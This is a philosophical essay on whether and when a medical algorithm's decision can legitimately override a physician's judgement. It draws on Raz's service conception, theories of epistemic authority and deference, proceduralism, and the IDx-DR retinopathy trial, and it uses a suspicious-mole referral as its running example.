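# When an algorithm's decision has legitimate authority over a physician's: the criteria proposed for medical AI

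## What does it mean for a decision to have legitimate authority?

A medical algorithm takes data about a patient, such as a scan, a blood test or records, and returns a diagnosis, a risk score or a recommended course of action. Many are machine-learning models, which developers fit to large numbers of past cases instead of writing the rules by hand. Clinicians usually treat the output as advice. Nickel (2022), in *Trust in medical artificial intelligence*, cites Durán and Jongsma for the standard view that algorithms supply input to a clinical decision but cannot themselves decide how to act on it. But a hospital or health service can also let the output determine what happens to the patient, and a physician who disagrees then has to ask whether she ought to go along with it. That is a question about authority, which political philosophers have written about for centuries, mostly in relation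 to governments.

Suppose a 60-year-old man shows his general practitioner a dark mole on his back. A nurse photographs it, and the practice's algorithm returns "benign, discharge". But the physician has examined the mole through a magnifier, is concerned about its border, and wants to refer the man to a dermatologist.

The discharge might prevail over the physician's judgment in several ways, most of which don't involve authority. If the booking software offers no referral form for patients with a benign result, the practice has used its power to prevent her from referring. If the program displays a dozen near-identical moles that biopsies showed to be harmless, and she changes her mind, she has been persuaded and no disagreement remains. She might also treat the output as advice and weigh it with the mole's border and the family history when deciding whether to refer the man. Authority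 is involved only when she could refer him, remains unconvinced, and still has a reason to discharge him because that was the output. Robert Paul Wolff, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) quotes, described obedience as "doing what he tells you to do because he tells you to do it". Philosophers call such a reason content-independent. It comes from the source of the directive, so an output of "refer" would have given her the same kind of reason to refer.

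Legitimate authority is a standing to decide that gives others a moral reason to comply. If every physician in a practice follows an algorithm because they believe they must, the algorithm has what philosophers call de facto authority, but the physicians may be mistaken that they must follow it. This distinction is easy to miss because many writers outside political philosophy, following Max Weber, call any authority "legitimate" if people generally accept it. A survey in which nine in ten physicians said they deferred to the algorithm would establish its legitimacy in Weber's sense, but not whether they ought to defer to it.

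### Being an authority and being in authority

A dermatologist is an authority on skin, while a ward manager is in authority over the ward. Ehrenberg (2020), in *Medical complicity and the legitimacy of practical authority*, uses the phrases "an authority" and "in authority" to separate epistemic authority, which gives people reasons to believe something, from practical authority, which gives them reasons to act. If an algorithm has an excellent record on moles, its output could be a strong reason for a physician to believe that a patient's mole is harmless (Linda Zagzebski has a theory of deference in matters of belief). Showing that the physician must discharge the patient while she still doubts the result requires a further argument.

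Sometimes expertise supplies much of that argument. Parents have the right to give their children orders partly because they know better what is good for them, and military commanders have the right to give orders partly because they know more about an operation's aims and the relevant facts. Ehrenberg accepts both examples but warns against reducing practical authority to expertise. If it were only expertise, nobody would have a right to tell anyone else what to do, and a commander would only be informing his soldiers of reasons they already had. Ehrenberg considers this position coherent and calls it a kind of philosophical anarchism. In the case of the mole, it would mean that a physician who has given the output its full weight as evidence, and still finds the border suspicious, has no further reason to comply. Anyone who thinks she does have a further reason needs an account of practical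 authority.

Such an account has to allow for mistakes. Suppose the discharge stands and the mole turns out to be a melanoma. The verdict was wrong, but the physician may still have had a duty to comply with it. If only correct verdicts could bind her, she would have to judge each one herself before she knew whether to obey it, and by then she would have no use for an authority. Being right is also not enough to confer authority. If a stranger in the waiting room glances at the mole and correctly pronounces it harmless, the physician has no duty to follow his opinion.

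*From the Editor* (2017), which introduced an issue of the *AMA Journal of Ethics* on legitimacy and authority, explained that health care needs a notion of legitimacy separate from correctness because there is vast yet reasonable disagreement about how to allocate resources, such as what an insurer must cover or what physicians should ration at the bedside. A disagreement about the mole is different because it has a correct answer, which a biopsy would reveal. Authority can still have a role here because someone has to act before the answer is known, and the parties differ in how often they get such answers right.

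### Raz's service conception

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known account of when one party's directives bind another. He set it out in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), then modified parts of it and defended it against critics in *The Problem of Authority* (2006). He called it the service conception because it holds that an authority gains its legitimacy by helping people do what they already had reason to do. *The Service Conception* (Kirby, 2017) separates the account into its conditions, each of which sets a requirement for a clinical algorithm.

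According to the **dependence thesis**, authoritative directives should rest on reasons that already apply to the people who receive them. In the case of the mole, the physician's reasons include the man's health, his wishes, the scar a biopsy would leave, and the claims of other patients waiting for the same dermatologist. An algorithm that a health service had tuned to reduce its spending, regardless of harm to patients, would fail this condition even if it reduced spending effectively.

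The failure can be hard to see because it can result from the choice of a single number. A typical model produces a probability *p* that the mole is malignant, and somebody has to choose the cut-off above which the output becomes "refer". If a missed melanoma is 99 times as bad as a needless referral, referring is the better choice whenever 99 × *p* is greater than 1 − *p*, that is, whenever *p* is above 1 in 100. A developer who sets the cut-off at 5 in 100 to shorten the queue has in effect decided that a missed melanoma is only 19 times as bad. The physician may have no reason to share that valuation, and she cannot tell from the output "benign" that it was used.

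Kirby's statement of the dependence thesis requires directives to come from the authority's own attempt to assess and weigh the physician's reasons, so a good match with those reasons is not enough. A model that converts pixels into a probability does not attempt anything, so a strict reader of Raz could deny that an algorithm can be an authority at all. Nickel's work suggests a way round this. He argues that clinicians who rely on an algorithm to answer a medical question give it "discretionary authority" over that question, and he sketches a view on which the people who design and deploy the system exercise this authority through it. They also owe the clinician a system that does its job. On that reading, the dependence thesis applies to whoever chose the cut-off.

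The **normal justification thesis** is the centre of the theory. It holds that authority is normally justified when the person subject to it would act better on the reasons she already has by accepting the directives as binding than by following her own judgement. The comparison is between these two policies over many cases. Suppose a physician and an algorithm each judge 1,000 moles, and she is right about 900 while the algorithm is right about 940. They disagree on 100 moles, of which the algorithm is right about 70 and she is right about 30. She would make 40 fewer mistakes by always complying than by always following her own judgement. She would do better still by overriding the algorithm only in the 30 cases where she is right, but she is equally convinced in all 100, so she cannot identify those 30 unless something else distinguishes them.

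Under Raz's thesis, authority depends on who is subject to it. If her colleague, who spent ten years in a pigmented-lesion clinic, is right about 960 of the same moles, the algorithm has authority over her but not over him. The thesis also covers all the reasons that bear on the decision, not only the correct diagnosis. A validation study that compares the algorithm's outputs with biopsy results therefore tests only part of what Raz requires. It does not test whether patients fare better when physicians treat the outputs as binding in ordinary practice, where photographs may be blurred and histories missing.

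Under the **pre-emption thesis**, complying with an authority means letting its verdict replace one's own weighing of the reasons, whereas advice is added to that weighing. Raz analysed a binding directive as a reason to do as directed combined with an "exclusionary" reason not to act on considerations that point the other way. The physician may still think that the border looks bad, but she is not permitted to refer the man because of it. This rule is severe for a good reason. If the model has already used the shape of the border in reaching its output, a physician who weighs the border against that output counts the same evidence twice and returns to the policy that produced 40 extra mistakes.

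The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that pre-emption can have a limited scope. For example, a manager's instructions may override an employee's views about efficiency but leave the employee free to object that a task is dangerous or immoral. Similarly, an algorithm that receives only a photograph might pre-empt only the physician's reading of the mole's appearance. She could still consider facts missing from the photograph, such as the man's report that the mole bled last week or that his brother died of melanoma. This limit seems reasonable, but it could leave the algorithm with little authority, since a physician who wants to refer can nearly always find some such fact. Researchers can measure whether these facts improve her decisions, and the scope of pre-emption ought to depend on the result.

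Raz added an **independence condition**, which requires that deciding the matter well be more important than deciding it for oneself. People shape their lives partly by choosing their projects, commitments and relationships, so some choices are worth making personally even if another party would make them better. Deciding whether a patient's mole is malignant is not a choice about the physician's own life, so any objection she has to losing that decision must rest on something other than her autonomy. The patient does have a choice to make about his own life. He may prefer a small scar to months of worry, or the reverse, and a more accurate estimate of his risk does not settle which.

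It is less clear whether the physician has to know all this. Raz wrote in 2006 that "to exist authorities must be knowable", which implies that a subject must be able to form reliable beliefs about who has authority over her. Kirby argues that other parts of Raz's work suggest the opposite, and that Raz cannot hold both views. If knowledge is not required, a superior algorithm would bind every physician with access to it even if its test results were unpublished, which is hard to believe. If knowledge is required, the physician must be able to establish by a reasonable inquiry that the algorithm meets Raz's conditions. For an opaque model, one whose route from input to output people cannot follow, that inquiry would have to rely on the model's track record.

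For Raz, whether a physician consents to an algorithm's authority hardly matters. Consent can at most make an authority legitimate when it narrowly misses the other conditions. Ehrenberg counts this as a strength of the theory, since children and conscripts can have a duty to obey without having consented. A physician's objection that nobody asked her before the practice installed the algorithm does not by itself give Raz a reason to think that it lacks authority over her.

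### Physicians as experts and as subjects

Applbaum (2017), in *The Idea of Legitimate Authority in the Practice of Medicine*, argues that physicians "do not govern their patients" and have no authority over them. He grants that physicians are epistemic authorities, so a patient who cannot assess a medical claim has reason to believe it because a physician makes it. Their advice, however, is like a weather forecaster's advice to carry an umbrella. A listener who ignores the forecaster will probably get wet, though he has not wronged the forecaster or forfeited any entitlement, and the radio station may not punish him. Likewise, a patient who doesn't take his tablets is unlikely to get better, but he has violated no duty to his physician.

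Accuracy alone does not give an algorithm a right to be obeyed, just as superior knowledge alone gives a physician no authority over her patient. But the two cases differ in who bears the risk. A patient who refuses his tablets risks his own health, whereas a physician who rejects a better judgement than her own risks her patient's. She already owes him competent care, and a defender of the algorithm can argue that this duty obliges her to comply. Applbaum's umbrella example does not refute that argument.

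Applbaum thinks physicians can be under authority, but he holds that only a free group agent can legitimately govern someone, and only if it counts that person as a free member. A group agent is a body that can consider reasons, choose in light of them and act on the choice. A hospital, a practice group or a specialty board can do this, but the medical profession as a whole cannot. A physician may belong to such a body without having consented, either because she has voluntarily accepted the benefits of its cooperation or because she is committed to an end she cannot reach without it. His example is a transplant surgeon who wants scarce organs to go where they do the most good. If that requires a single national matching programme under a governing board, and an adequate programme exists, she is committed to accepting the board's rule even if she could have designed a better programme herself.

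Applbaum does not discuss algorithms, but his theory fairly plainly gives them no authority of their own, since a skin-lesion model is not a group agent and no physician is a member of it. A hospital that resolves to let the model's verdicts stand may well have authority over its staff, and a physician who complies is then obeying the hospital. Raz's theory supports much the same conclusion, since it too concerns the authority of one agent over another. In a passage that Kirby quotes, Raz mentions "technical devices" alongside authority and advice, as things a person can let herself be guided by without giving up her own judgement. An algorithm might be just an unusually good device, in which case any duty to follow it would have to come from elsewhere. On either theory, "the algorithm's authority" is best taken as shorthand for the authority of the people or bodies who decide that its outputs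 should be followed.

Applbaum also weakens Raz's claim that a legitimate authority can impose duties. He claims only that it can change a person's position, for instance by making her liable to a penalty she may not justly complain about. So a physician who refers the man against hospital policy might do nothing morally wrong, and the hospital might still be entitled to discipline her. This combination is uncomfortable but familiar from civil disobedience. Showing that she ought to comply requires the stronger claim that the directive gives her a moral reason to do so.

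Ehrenberg takes up the stronger claim by asking what could justify a physician in obeying a lawful government directive to act against her best medical judgement. The cases behind his question include force-feeding hunger strikers and medical participation in torture, but he defines the problem broadly enough to leave open whether obedience could be justified. He sets aside any threats the government may make, since he wants to know whether the directive itself could bind her. Following Raz, he looks for the answer in expertise. The physician knows more medicine than the government, but the government may know more about coordinating people's behaviour and about the social good. A directive could therefore be legitimate even if it is medically second-best, because it may serve these other aims.

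In the mole case, a hospital that lets an algorithm overrule a physician claims that she has made a mistake within her own field, whereas a government that overrules her claims to know something outside it. The hospital's directive is easier to justify in one respect, because it is meant to serve the same patient she is trying to serve, so she does not have to trade his interests against anyone else's. But the hospital cannot rely on the division of labour that supported the government's claim, so it has to show that the algorithm is better than she is at what she spent years learning to do.

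According to Raz, as Kirby reconstructs him, a physician can rationally follow an algorithm she disagrees with, even though acting against one's own best judgement may seem irrational. She has two judgements to consider, one about the mole and one about who should decide about moles. If she has good grounds for thinking that the algorithm does better than she does in cases like this one, then by complying she sets aside her view of the mole and acts on her view of the whole situation.

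### Four roles for an algorithm

The discussion so far has assumed that the algorithm's output is meant to be binding. In practice an algorithm can have one of four roles, which differ in what happens to the man with the mole when his physician disagrees with the output.

As an **adviser**, the algorithm contributes evidence and the physician makes the decision, here to refer the patient. The algorithm's output needs at most epistemic authority. Nickel's account suggests that the physician may still hand over some of her discretion, even if the product is labelled as decision support, because she may come to answer a question largely from a colour-coded risk score when she used to rely on her own observations.

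As a **default**, the algorithm's output takes effect unless the physician overrides it, perhaps by entering a written reason. The patient still gets his referral if she does. She keeps the final say when her decision differs from the algorithm's, but she is meant to let passing doubts go and override the output only when her doubts are serious. One could see this as partial pre-emption.

When the algorithm serves as a **second key**, a certain step requires both the physician's approval and a matching output from the algorithm. If that step is discharge, the man goes to the dermatologist because the physician hasn't approved discharge. If it is referral, he goes home because the algorithm's output doesn't support referral. A second key can therefore guard against missed cancers or limit referrals, depending on which step requires it.

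Where the algorithm has the **final say**, the discharge stands even if the physician disagrees. Only this role requires full practical authority over her, meaning that she ought to comply even when she believes the decision is wrong. An institution can assign the role by changing a software setting, but that does not settle whether she has a moral reason to accept the result.

Philosophers, physicians and lawyers have proposed six main criteria for whether an algorithm's decision has legitimate authority over a physician's. The algorithm should be more accurate than the physician it overrules, and its errors should not fall unfairly on some groups of patients. Many hold that a binding decision must come with reasons that the physician and the patient can examine, and that some person or body must be answerable for it, able to justify it when asked and bearing the consequences if it was wrong.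 The fifth criterion is proper authorisation, which Raz's theory may undervalue. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that the normal justification thesis fails to capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate, so the procedure that put a decision-maker in place may matter in its own right. The sixth is respect for the patient's own values, which Raz's independence condition already suggests. These criteria can conflict, most obviously when nobody can explain the most accurate model.

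## Can an algorithm be an authority on what to believe?

Most arguments for letting an algorithm overrule a physician begin with what she ought to believe. If its outputs about moles are right more often than her judgements, she should presumably believe them, and a duty to act on them might follow. In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), the philosopher Linda Zagzebski gave a demanding account of deference by applying Raz's pre-emption thesis to belief. Popowicz (2021), in *Doctor Knows Best*, quotes her central claim that an authority's belief gives me a reason that "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing p". So if a physician recognises an algorithm as an authority on moles and it returns "benign", she should believe that the mole is benign because of that output alone, and no longer count either the border that worried her or any signs she noticed that the mole was harmless.

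According to Zagzebski, as Croce summarises her in *Expert-Oriented Abilities vs. Novice-Oriented Abilities*, it is rational for a layperson to believe on authority when she conscientiously judges that the authority is more likely than she is to form true beliefs and avoid false ones in the domain. If she then gives her own reasons any weight, her confidence will differ from the authority's. Since the authority is better placed than she is, the difference will probably take her further from the truth. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, calls this the track-record argument. He thinks it has special appeal for AI because some narrow systems are highly accurate and do not get tired.

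The argument has a gap, because a physician's own reasons can add information even when the algorithm is more accurate than she is. Suppose an algorithm labels 1,000 moles benign and 20 of them, or 2 per cent, turn out to be malignant. The physician was suspicious of 100 of the 1,000. If 2 of those 100 are malignant, her suspicion carried no information, and she should have put the risk at 2 per cent whatever she thought of a mole's border. But if 10 of the 100 are malignant, the risk was 10 per cent for the moles she suspected and about 1 per cent for the other 900, and a physician who replaced her own reasons with the output would have misjudged the risk in both groups. The algorithm would still be more accurate overall, with 980 moles classified correctly to her 900.

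A physician loses nothing by dropping her own view only if P(malignant | output and her view) = P(malignant | output). The algorithm can be more accurate than she is without this being true. A defender of pre-emption can reply that she rarely knows whether the equation holds, and that if she overrates her hunches she may do worse than if she had ignored them. That reply is fair where no one has collected the data, but a clinic can test whether the equation holds by recording its physicians' suspicions and following up the patients.

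### Objections to replacing one's own reasons

*Epistemic authority and medical AI* (Kerasidou and Kerasidou, 2025) cites Jennifer Lackey and Rico Hauswald for the view that pre-emption is never epistemically justified. According to Lange, Lackey objects that pre-emption can entrench people in irrational or corrupt communities, because those who have learned to set aside their own reasons and trust a bad authority have little basis for reassessing it. Lange thinks the danger is greater with AI because a human expert who is wrong may hesitate, contradict himself or depart from the accepted methods of his field, whereas an algorithm's mistaken "benign" looks exactly like a correct one.

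Suppose a practice buys a new camera and its algorithm starts to miss melanomas. The physicians might first notice that the outputs look wrong. If they have all stopped forming their own views of moles, nobody will notice until the cancers appear. Pre-emption could therefore be bad policy for the practice even if it is good policy for each physician. Zagzebski's defenders answer that a physician can write down what she would have said without letting it affect what she believes, and the practice can audit the notes. This works only while she can still assess a mole herself, and Lange worries that specialists who always defer will lose that skill.

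Hauswald's position allows that machines can have authority, and Lange cites him in support of the claim that some AI systems qualify as "artificial epistemic authorities". One can consistently accept that an algorithm is an authority and deny that its verdict should replace every other reason.

Popowicz reports a different objection from Christoph Jäger, who argues that people often consult an authority because they want to understand something, and that a person who has discarded her own reasons cannot see how her new belief fits with the rest of what she knows. Lange argues that the loss is worse with an opaque model, since the physician gives up her own reasoning and gets none in return. How much this matters depends on her purpose. A verdict without reasons is nearly useless to her if she wants to learn dermatology, but a correct one may be all she needs when she has to assess a single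 mole quickly.

All these objections depend on the assumption that thinking for oneself is worth protecting. The chapter *Facing Epistemic Authorities* disputes this, arguing that the ideal of using one's own critical thinking without restriction is flawed and connecting it with conspiracy thinking and distrust of experts. A physician who can always find a reason to prefer her own opinion is not obviously thinking better than one who defers.

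### Patients and opaque algorithms

In *Healthy Mistrust*, Wolkenstein (2024) asks whether patients should let the results of opaque medical algorithms replace their other convictions. He starts from Jäger's definition of an epistemic authority, which is relative to a person, a domain, a time and a goal, such as true belief or understanding. The authority must be substantially better placed than the person to help her reach that goal, and she must correctly recognise this. Wolkenstein thinks a good diagnostic algorithm can meet this definition. As on Raz's theory, it could then be an authority for one person but not for another, and it could stop being one if its performance declined.

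Wolkenstein then suggests that many people distrust such algorithms because they fear pre-emption. Reluctance is understandable if accepting an algorithm as an authority means giving up all of one's own reasons in a matter of life and death. But he argues that pre-emption is the wrong response to an authority, so fear of it doesn't justify distrust. His arguments against pre-emption also support some caution, however, and he recommends a "healthy" mistrust that varies with the patient's situation. A patient with no prior opinion about her condition can accept the result, provided that licensing or audits have established the algorithm's reliability. If her doctor's opinion or another test conflicts with the result, she should weigh the two, and if they agree, the result adds support to theirs. She should also demand more when more is at stake. Wolkenstein wants to keep safeguards, but they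 need not be human, since a second algorithm could do the checking.

Wolkenstein acknowledges that he offers no evidence that fear of pre-emption drives people's distrust. He also allows that people may simply want to understand the grounds on which others treat them, in which case refuting pre-emption would not reassure them. His advice also fits physicians less well than patients. He finds acceptance easiest for someone who has no opinion, as many patients have none about their mole, but a physician who has examined it nearly always has one.

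Lange argues that a physician should treat the output as a contributory reason, added to her other reasons, and defer to it by default. She should withhold deference if the question lies outside the domain in which the system has been shown to work, if there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors, if a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees, or if she has independent evidence that the system plausibly did not consider. When none of these exceptions applies, she defers and ends up believing what Zagzebski would have her believe. How much the two views differ in practice therefore depends on how often physicians invoke the exceptions, and the exception for new evidence is broad. Lange expects few current systems to earn even this conditional deference, though he thinks narrowly focused imaging systems that have undergone rigorous clinical validation come close.

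### Accuracy, understanding and method

Lange's rule applies only to systems that are authorities, and philosophers disagree about what makes a system one. In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, Bjerring and Busch treat superior performance as enough to create a duty. They say that AI systems will arguably surpass practitioners in accuracy, reliability and knowledge, and that practitioners will then have a "prima facie epistemic and professional obligation" to bring their own conclusions into line with the systems' outputs. A prima facie obligation holds unless something weightier opposes it, and Bjerring and Busch also argue that relying on opaque systems conflicts with the ideals of patient-centred medicine. Their position therefore doesn't support the claim that physicians must follow a system simply because it is more accurate.

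The word "professional" matters here, since it is the patient who bears the cost if a physician clings to a less reliable opinion.

Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, reject the idea that accuracy can make an AI system an expert. They draw on virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge through the knower's intellectual abilities, and argue that expertise requires a relation to understanding that AI systems lack. Kerasidou and Kerasidou describe what is missing as the ability to recognise that something is true, appreciate why its truth matters, and act on it. Ferrario and colleagues instead propose a hybrid agent, formed when a person successfully appropriates an AI system. They argue that this hybrid can be both an expert and an authority, and that it is the proper object of trust.

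The hybrid is a plausible account of a dermatologist who has worked with an algorithm for years and knows how it tends to perform. A patient might well defer to the two together. The account is much less help to a physician who thinks the output is wrong, because there is then no joint verdict for anyone to defer to, and she still has to decide how much weight to give the algorithm.

Authority may not require understanding. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, point out that comparing AI with human experts can show that AI is a potential source of epistemic authority and trust, even if the comparison isn't meant to prove that AI is an expert. They suggest that AI may be both a scientific instrument and an expert. Lange finds it compelling that some AI systems already serve as epistemic authorities, and concludes that theories on which an authority must have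 beliefs are mistaken. That inference will not persuade anyone who doesn't share the intuition. A pregnancy test is a better example. A woman can learn from a test strip that she is pregnant, although the strip understands nothing, because the line is reliably connected to pregnancy. Similarly, a lack of understanding may disqualify an algorithm from teaching a physician dermatology but not from telling the physician which moles to worry about.

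Popowicz instead locates authority in a method of inquiry. His example is a scaly rash that spread up his own arms. He suspected his new foam mattress and told his dermatologist so on two visits. On the second, the dermatologist replied, "Forget about the mattress." Popowicz dropped the idea, and he thinks he was right to. The dermatologist was ruling on what counted as good evidence, not asking him to accept a diagnosis on trust. That is a question about how to conduct the inquiry, and the dermatologist could settle it because he had mastered a practice that Popowicz had not. On this view, the practice holds the ultimate authority, and the physician is a "middle-man" who speaks for it. The patient can still contribute evidence and disagree, as long as he accepts the physician's guidance on how to weigh the evidence.

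### Correlations, causes and randomised trials

Kerasidou and Kerasidou use this theory to argue that medical AI is a tool, not an authority. If authority belongs to a method, they reason, then an output's authority depends on the method that produced it. Medical science, as they describe it, forms and tests hypotheses to learn what causes what. Machine learning looks for correlations in a mass of data, with no prior hypothesis, and its findings apply only to the setting that supplied the data. Its outputs therefore don't come from the method that gives medicine its authority. Until medicine changes its aims, they conclude, AI should "submit to the epistemic authority of medical practice" and join the other instruments physicians use.

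Popowicz does not draw this conclusion. He thinks that if AI systems could fill all of a doctor's roles, there might be little need to defer to doctors. But he considers that day distant, and he worries that opaque systems would make it harder for doctor and patient to inquire together. His theory supports the verdict that AI is a tool only with the added premise that medicine's method is a search for causes.

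That premise is only partly true. Physicians use treatments whose workings nobody has explained, such as lithium, the ethicist Alex London's example. Kerasidou and Kerasidou accept this, but answer that medicine tries to close such gaps, partly through randomised controlled trials, and that accepting something merely because it works is a pragmatic choice, not an epistemic one.

This answer conflates knowing that something causes an effect with knowing how it does so. A randomised trial assigns patients by chance to a treatment or a comparison, so that a difference in outcomes larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the treatment. It can show that lithium steadies mood without showing how. Medicine ranks evidence that a treatment works above an understanding of how it works. Popowicz describes a hierarchy of evidence with systematic reviews and randomised trials at the top,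 and expert judgement and reasoning from mechanisms at the bottom. Kerasidou and Kerasidou describe the same ranking. A drug trial counts as data science under a contrast they also quote, in which traditional science aims at infallible knowledge and data science aims at fallible statistical knowledge.

Diagnosis fits the premise even less well. An irregular border is a sign of melanoma, not a cause, and a physician who reads it relies on its tendency to accompany the disease. She may also know why it does, knowledge a mole classifier will never have, but her diagnosis can be correct and well supported without it.

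Suppose that a health service randomly assigns practices either to ordinary care or to care in which the algorithm determines who sees a dermatologist. After five years, patients at the practices using the algorithm have had fewer advanced melanomas and no more needless biopsies. The model found only correlations, but the health service now has causal evidence, from one of medicine's most respected methods, that using the model improves results. Randomised trials of AI in clinical practice already exist, and Lange cites a 2024 review of them. On Popowicz's theory, an opinion has authority because it results from a practice that is a good way of reaching the truth, and the theory allows a system with this evidence behind it to belong to such a practice. The argument from correlation still counts against an algorithm tested only on stored images.

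Even a successful trial shows only that a system worked for certain patients in certain clinics. It is hard to predict where the system will stop working without knowing how it reaches its outputs. A skin cancer model, for example, might learn to associate a ruler in the photograph with cancer, because dermatologists tend to measure the moles that worry them. It would then fail in a practice where nurses put a ruler in every picture. Drug trials have the same limitation, but pharmacologists who know a drug's mechanism can often guess which patients will respond differently.

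The other worry, from Popowicz's dermatologist, is that a classifier that returns "benign" gives a physician no guidance on whether to pursue the patient's story about a mattress. A system that converses could produce such guidance, but a trial of its diagnoses would not have tested the guidance. A validated classifier therefore has at most the authority of a very good laboratory test, whose result a sensible physician believes but does not treat as guidance on how to practise medicine.

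### Authority over one question at a time

The discretionary authority that Nickel describes suits a source with such narrow strengths, because a clinician can grant it for one question and withhold it for all others. He borrows the idea of discretion from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who applied it to questions that principles set in advance do not settle. For example, a clinician might let an application estimate which patients are likely to return to hospital within 30 days. She expects it to do this well, and is entitled to, because that is what the application is for.

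Nickel proposes that clinicians ask which question they are handing over to the algorithm, whether there are good epistemic and pragmatic reasons for doing so, whether those reasons are available to them, and whether the algorithm's authority has proper limits. A hospital that secretly used the readmission scores to compare its clinicians' performance would fail the third of these tests. The algorithm's authority exceeds its limits when clinicians trust its output despite warning signs in their own judgement, a tendency known as automation bias.

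Nickel's pragmatic reasons include lower costs and greater consistency between physicians on a ward. These may be good reasons for a hospital to adopt the scores, but they are not reasons to believe them. The money the software saves does not make a frail patient less likely to be readmitted. Nickel's discretionary authority thus mixes grounds for belief with grounds for action, and an output can have strong grounds for one and weak grounds for the other.

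### From "believe this" to "do this"

Suppose an algorithm gives the same risk of stroke for two patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that makes strokes more likely. Their physician believes both outputs. She may still prescribe an anticoagulant for only one of them, because the other has a high risk of bleeding and the drug would probably do him more harm than good. Even if the algorithm had estimated the bleeding risk too, somebody would have to decide how many bleeds are worth accepting to prevent a stroke. Popowicz limits physicians' authority in the same way. A doctor can correct a patient who misjudges how likely a side effect is, but has no authority to tell her that she should not mind it.

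People easily overlook the step from authority on what is true to authority on what to do. Milella and Cabitza (2026) use "algority" for the propensity to confer epistemic authority on algorithms where one might otherwise defer to human experts. They describe that authority as covering what is true "and, consequently, what it is better to do", but "consequently" needs an argument that they don't supply there. The need for one is easier to miss when an algorithm returns "discharge" instead of a probability, because the output already has the form of a decision.

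A physician can also have a reason to act on a judgment without having a reason to believe it. A hospital may order her to discharge a man whose mole she believes is malignant, but it cannot order her to believe that the mole is harmless. Its reasons for the order, such as treating like patients alike, may have no bearing on whether she is right. Only evidence about the mole, or about the algorithm's record with similar moles, gives her a reason to believe that it is harmless. If the record is good enough, she should change her mind. If she has weighed it and still believes that the man has cancer, the hospital needs a reason for her to comply that does not depend on changing her mind.

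## Is greater accuracy enough to make an algorithm's decision binding?

According to proceduralism, a view in political philosophy, a decision is legitimate if an appropriate procedure produced it, even if the decision is mistaken. For example, a prison officer who suspects that a jury has convicted the wrong man still has to keep him in his cell. The officer has a reason to comply because of how the court reached its verdict. A hospital could try to give its physicians the same kind of reason to comply with an algorithm. In *Algorithmic legitimacy in clinical decision-making* (2023), the philosopher Sune Holm applies proceduralism to clinicians who let an opaque algorithm decide whether to refer a patient.

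Holm builds on the claim that a procedure with certain properties, Q, passes a normative property such as legitimacy on to its outputs. Monaghan (2022) calls this the transmission thesis in *The Limits of Instrumental Proceduralism*. A bribed judge's ruling has no legitimacy, so proceduralists have to say what belongs in Q. Some candidates, such as accuracy, are instrumental, meaning they matter because of the results they help produce. Others are supposed to matter whatever their effect on results, and Holm considers three of these non-instrumental properties: keeping features such as race out of the inputs, applying the same cut-off to everyone, and being explainable. He argues that referral decisions in primary care need none of these three, only accuracy and a fair distribution of errors. He does not extend this conclusion to treatment decisions.

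### A referral decided from photographs

Holm's main example is IDx-DR, a system that checks people with diabetes for diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease that can cause blindness. A member of the practice's staff takes two photographs of each eye and uploads them. Within minutes the software reports either that it has detected more than mild retinopathy and the patient should see an eye specialist, or that it has not and the patient should be rescreened in 12 months. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it in April 2018 as the first autonomous diagnostic AI system in any field of medicine. Holm assumes for the sake of argument that the result determines what happens to the patient. However, the FDA, in a summary that Innolitics republishes in *IDx-DR*, tells physicians to review the results and advise patients about referral.

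The evidence for the authorisation came from a trial that Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) describe in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. They enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy at 10 American primary care sites. The staff who took the photographs had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. Specialist photographers then took wider, stereoscopic pictures of the same patients, along with a scan that measures swelling in the retina. Expert readers in Wisconsin graded the pictures and scans without knowing what IDx-DR had found.

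Both IDx-DR and the readers produced a usable result for 819 participants. The readers found more than mild retinopathy in 198, and IDx-DR detected 173 of these, a sensitivity of 87.4 per cent. It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621, a specificity of 89.5 per cent. The headline figures of 87.2 and 90.7 per cent come from a statistical model, which corrected the specificity for the trial's extra recruitment of patients with high blood sugar. The manufacturer funded the trial, but an outside firm locked the software beforehand and denied the manufacturer access to it until the trial ended.

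The estimated sensitivity was above the 85 per cent target, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 81.8 to 91.2 per cent, so the true figure could be below the target. Statistically, the trial ruled out a sensitivity below 75 per cent. That is good evidence that the system works, though weaker than the statement that it "exceeded" its endpoint might suggest.

### Counting only correct decisions

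If specialist appointments are limited and should go to people who have retinopathy, it seems rational to use whichever procedure gets the most referrals right. Patients have the same reason to prefer it, since it gives each of them, as far as they know, the best chance of a correct decision. Holm calls the view that only accuracy matters "Accuratism". He finds a version of it in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, where Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue that decision-makers should usually estimate each person's risk as accurately as they can, choose an acceptable level of risk, and treat everyone above that level alike. Their argument is about social welfare, but Holm restates it in terms of accuracy and thinks the change makes no substantive difference.

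If "accuracy" means the share of decisions that are correct, the more accurate procedure can be one that never finds a case. In a practice where 1 in 10 patients has retinopathy, a system with IDx-DR's trial results would classify about 89.3 per cent of patients correctly. Sending every patient home would be correct for about 90 per cent. To avoid this result, a defender of accuracy has to count a missed case as worse than a needless appointment and decide how much worse, as somebody must when choosing the cut-off for a mole.

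Another question is whether the algorithm must be good or merely better than the alternative. The philosopher David Estlund, whom Monaghan criticises, asks only that a democratic procedure do better than chance. Monaghan replies with the example of a court that decides guilt by tossing a weighted coin and is right 50.01 per cent of the time. Nobody would accept its verdicts, so he requires a procedure to be highly reliable. He sets aside the argument that people might have to follow a poor procedure because it is the best they have, since that argument rests on consequences rather than the procedure's own merits.

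In a clinic, someone has to decide the same day whether a patient sees a specialist, and a physician who can't read retinal photographs does not help the patient by rejecting a mediocre algorithm and guessing. Raz's normal justification thesis would support following the algorithm here. Monaghan's requirement is more useful to the people who run the clinic, because they can look for a third option, such as sending the photographs to a specialist elsewhere.

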